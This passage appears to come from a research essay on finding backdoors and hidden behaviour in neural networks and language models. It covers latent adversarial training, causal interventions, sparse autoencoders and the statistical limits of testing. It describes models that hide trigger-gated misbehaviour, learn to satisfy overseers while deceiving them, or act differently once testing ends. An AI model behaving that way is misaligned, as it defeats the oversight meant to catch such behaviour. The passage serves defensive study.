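Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors, and the overseer is 90% sure that the model misbehaves when it sees them. The penalty is the product of the two probabilities, 0.9 in a million per input. Over ten million inputs, the overseer should expect about nine cases of misbehavior. A far-fetched description gets a small penalty because inputs that match it are unlikely, so nobody has to list forbidden descriptions.

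The second factor is the hard part. The overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. Hubinger's overseer is a human working with copies of the model and tools for inspecting it. The overseer starts out uncertain and stays that way unless the model is transparent enough to change the overseer's mind, so an opaque model fails by default. Hubinger considers it most critical that some capable model is transparent enough to pass. If no method can make models that transparent, he sees little chance for the approach.

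The argument shows what a guarantee would require, and why input tests can't supply it even in principle when the dangerous input is impossible to construct. It doesn't show that current interventions can give guarantees.

Suppose the search could edit the model's internals directly instead of describing inputs. A small edit would turn "misbehave if the product matches" into "misbehave". This would distinguish the model from a good one if the good one needed a larger edit. But a good model may be able to predict what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit could make it act on that prediction, so it would look dangerous because of a useful skill. Someone could also disguise the check so thoroughly that no small edit activates it. Christiano's conjecture about distinguishing mechanisms is meant partly to settle how well such disguises can work.

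Training against an overseer also rewards a model that satisfies the overseer without being good. If the overseer misses one form of bad behaviour, training favours that form. Hubinger answers that the check only has to work early, before the model has learned to deceive. This is reasonable for a developer who controls the whole training run, but it doesn't help someone who receives a finished model.

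### Training on altered activations

Latent adversarial training is the practical relative of this idea. The adversary looks for neither an input nor a description, but for a change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, and training then adjusts the weights $w$ so that the model behaves well in spite of the change:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{|\delta|\,\le\,\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_{H \leftarrow H(x)+\delta}(x)\big)\Big]$$

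The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model behaves badly, $\delta$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ limits its size. Wu and Wang's search for harmful scalings of neurons has the same inner step, but they used it to decide which neurons to remove.

The small backdoored network, with output a + 10·h, shows how this can work without the trigger. On natural inputs h is 0. If the adversary raises it to 0.5, the output goes up by 5. Training reduces the weight of 10 until raising h no longer changes the output, which leaves the clean network, even though nobody tried a large b. The same training would also disconnect the dead unit, which does no harm because the unit never did anything. So false alarms that would make a detector useless can be harmless in training, unless the states the adversary exploits also serve a useful purpose.

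The split network is harder for an adversary that improves its change step by step, because small changes to h2 and h3 leave their sum below the threshold and so give no information about how to improve the change.

Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that latent adversarial training usually made image and text models more robust to unfamiliar attacks than ordinary adversarial training did, and that it could remove backdoors without any examples of the trigger. Later that year, a group including two of the AuditBench researchers gave the adversary a particular bad behaviour to aim for. This made language models better at resisting prompts designed to defeat their safety rules, using a small fraction of the compute that a strong earlier defence needed, and helped remove backdoors whose triggers the trainers did not know. Researchers at Anthropic had found that ordinary adversarial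 training could make a backdoored language model recognise its trigger more precisely instead of dropping the behaviour.

These results support the idea that an internal state can stand in for an input that nobody has found. But they fall well short of what Christiano wanted, because researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and the adversary searched only for changes of limited size at layers the trainers chose. If a backdoor survived the search, there would be no sign that it had.

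### A cheaper search

The optimistic view combines three benefits: interventions might reduce the effort needed to find bad behaviour, show what causes it, or support a claim that there is none. The evidence differs a great deal between the three.

In some settings, there is good evidence that interventions help find the right test faster. Stimulating neurons was far quicker than searching for an image trigger one label at a time, and an internal target from a probe made it much easier to find text that makes a model underperform. This doesn't hold in every setting, since the best tools in AuditBench worked on the prompt. Someone who thinks interventions provide only more tests can still accept this benefit, because it concerns how quickly tests are found and not what kind of evidence they give.

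Asiaee addresses a statistical problem with directing the search. An experimenter who finds a few failures will naturally try more interventions like them, and the raw failure rate then overstates how often the explanation fails. Suppose 1% of the interventions in $\Pi$ swap a particular unit, and the explanation fails on all of these and on nothing else. If the experimenter devotes half the trials to that unit and draws the other half from $\Pi$, 50.5% of the trials will fail. Counting each failure as 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02 of a trial, restores the average to 1%, so the experimenter can study many more failures without changing the claim about $\Pi$.

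As the calculation for BAN showed, most flags can be false alarms when backdoors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 networks have a backdoor, and an internal tool flags 90% of those and 10% of the clean networks, only 90 of its 1,080 flags (8.3%) are correct.

Suppose the tester then tries to build, for each flagged network, an input that makes the unmodified network misbehave. If this keeps every true case and cuts the false alarms to 0.1% of clean networks, about 10 clean networks remain flagged, and the probability that a flagged network is a true case rises to about 90%.

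| Procedure | Backdoored networks flagged (of 100) | Clean networks flagged (of 9,900) | Chance that a flag means a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal tool alone | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Two such tools, with independent errors | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Internal tool, then input test | 90 | about 10 | about 90% |

The middle row is probably too generous. Two internal tools that both activate dormant units will both flag a dead-unit network, so their errors aren't independent. An input test avoids this kind of false alarm because it doesn't change the network, but it can still raise others. For example, the patch that looked like antlers was a real input that made a clean network answer "deer".

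The calculation is weakest in assuming that the input test confirms every true case. In Christiano's example, a tester who flags the RSA-2048 model and then looks for an input to confirm the flag will find none. If 30 of the 90 flagged backdoors need a trigger that nobody can construct, 60 of the 70 confirmed flags are still correct. But the roughly 1,010 networks with unconfirmed flags then include 30 with backdoors, or 3%, three times the rate the tester started with. Clearing a network because nobody could find a trigger would be a mistake here. The tester would have to examine what the dormant unit checks for and whether an input could satisfy it.

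### Locating the cause

Interventions give evidence about causes that input tests don't. Changing one unit in the four-unit loop answered a question that recording alone could not, and removing a few neurons from backdoored image classifiers stopped most attacks. A successful intervention shows that a component can produce an effect, but it takes more evidence to show that the component normally does so, or what it responds to.

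Lee and colleagues list three common faults in claims of this kind. The same intervention often affects several behaviours at once. It may shift behaviour on some inputs but not on others that look similar. Several features may also influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the cause.

An intervention can find a neuron that causes an output without showing what the neuron represents. For example, a model translating "the doctor" from English into Spanish has to choose a gender, and it picks the masculine "el". Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man, and every man a doctor. A neuron that makes the model write "el" may respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct grammar. Activating the neuron gives "el" in both cases. An input test, using a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, would help show which one the neuron responds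 to.

Measures of causal effect can blur things further. A common one, which Asiaee includes, compares the network's score $g$ on a clean run, on a corrupted run and on the corrupted run with a component restored:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}\right)$$

If the clean, corrupted and patched scores are 3, −1 and 2, the component recovers 3/4 of the behaviour. The clipping keeps each result between 0 and 1, as the error margins require, but it also counts harmful effects as zero. If a component fully restores the answer on half the prompts and makes it worse by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero before clipping, but its average $\Delta$ is 0.5.

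The clearest example of intervening on a cause in Lee and colleagues' review comes from networks designed to allow it. One such network, which grades arthritis from knee X-rays, had to predict concepts chosen by medical experts before giving its grade. When experts corrected its concept predictions, the grades improved significantly. The experts knew what each unit stood for because the network had been trained to match each unit to a concept. However, someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and they often don't carry over to another task.

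Large language models come with no such labels, so researchers try to recover them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to text about deception or power-seeking, and changing those features changed what the model wrote. They warn against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model that writes good crime fiction presumably needs a feature for deception, and amplifying it would make that model deceptive too.

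### Ruling out a hidden mechanism

A "test set for safety" would need the third benefit, which has the least support. If a tester runs 3,000 random trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This holds whether the trials are inputs or interventions. But a backdoor needs only one trigger, and how often that trigger turns up depends on the attacker rather than on how the tester samples.

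Hubinger works out how weak the guarantee is for ordinary tests, even under favourable assumptions. Let the model behave well in $n$ tests, then face $m$ inputs in use from exactly the same distribution. If every rate of misbehaviour was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in use is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean tests, the estimated chance of a failure is about 1% over ten thousand uses and about 50% over a million. The figure would be similar for a model that can't tell tests from use and misbehaves at random, at whatever rate gives it the best chance of misbehaving only after testing. The estimate doesn't cover a model that can tell the difference or that waits for a trigger.

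Interventions could in principle do better, because one internal state can stand for many inputs. In the clean network the output is a + 0·h, so no value of h can change it, and therefore no value of b can either, however large or hard to construct. This conclusion covers every input without sampling any, but it follows from the weights. Interventions that set h to particular values would only have illustrated it.

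The same argument fails for the dead-unit network, which is harmless even though some values of h would change its output. It also fails for language models. The last layer of a language model can produce nearly any next word, given the right activations, so every such model has some internal state that would make it write something terrible. Finding such a state is no evidence about whether the model is safe. The model is safe only if no input leads to such a state, and that depends on the layers before the intervention, which the intervention bypasses.

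Searching a network for a suspicious feature and not finding one is weak evidence that the network has no hidden behavior. The sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet covered a single layer and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations they were trained on, so they may have missed up to 35%. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes. The autoencoders could miss a check for the factors of RSA-2048 entirely, or they could represent it with a feature that never became active on the researchers' text because none of that text contained the factors.
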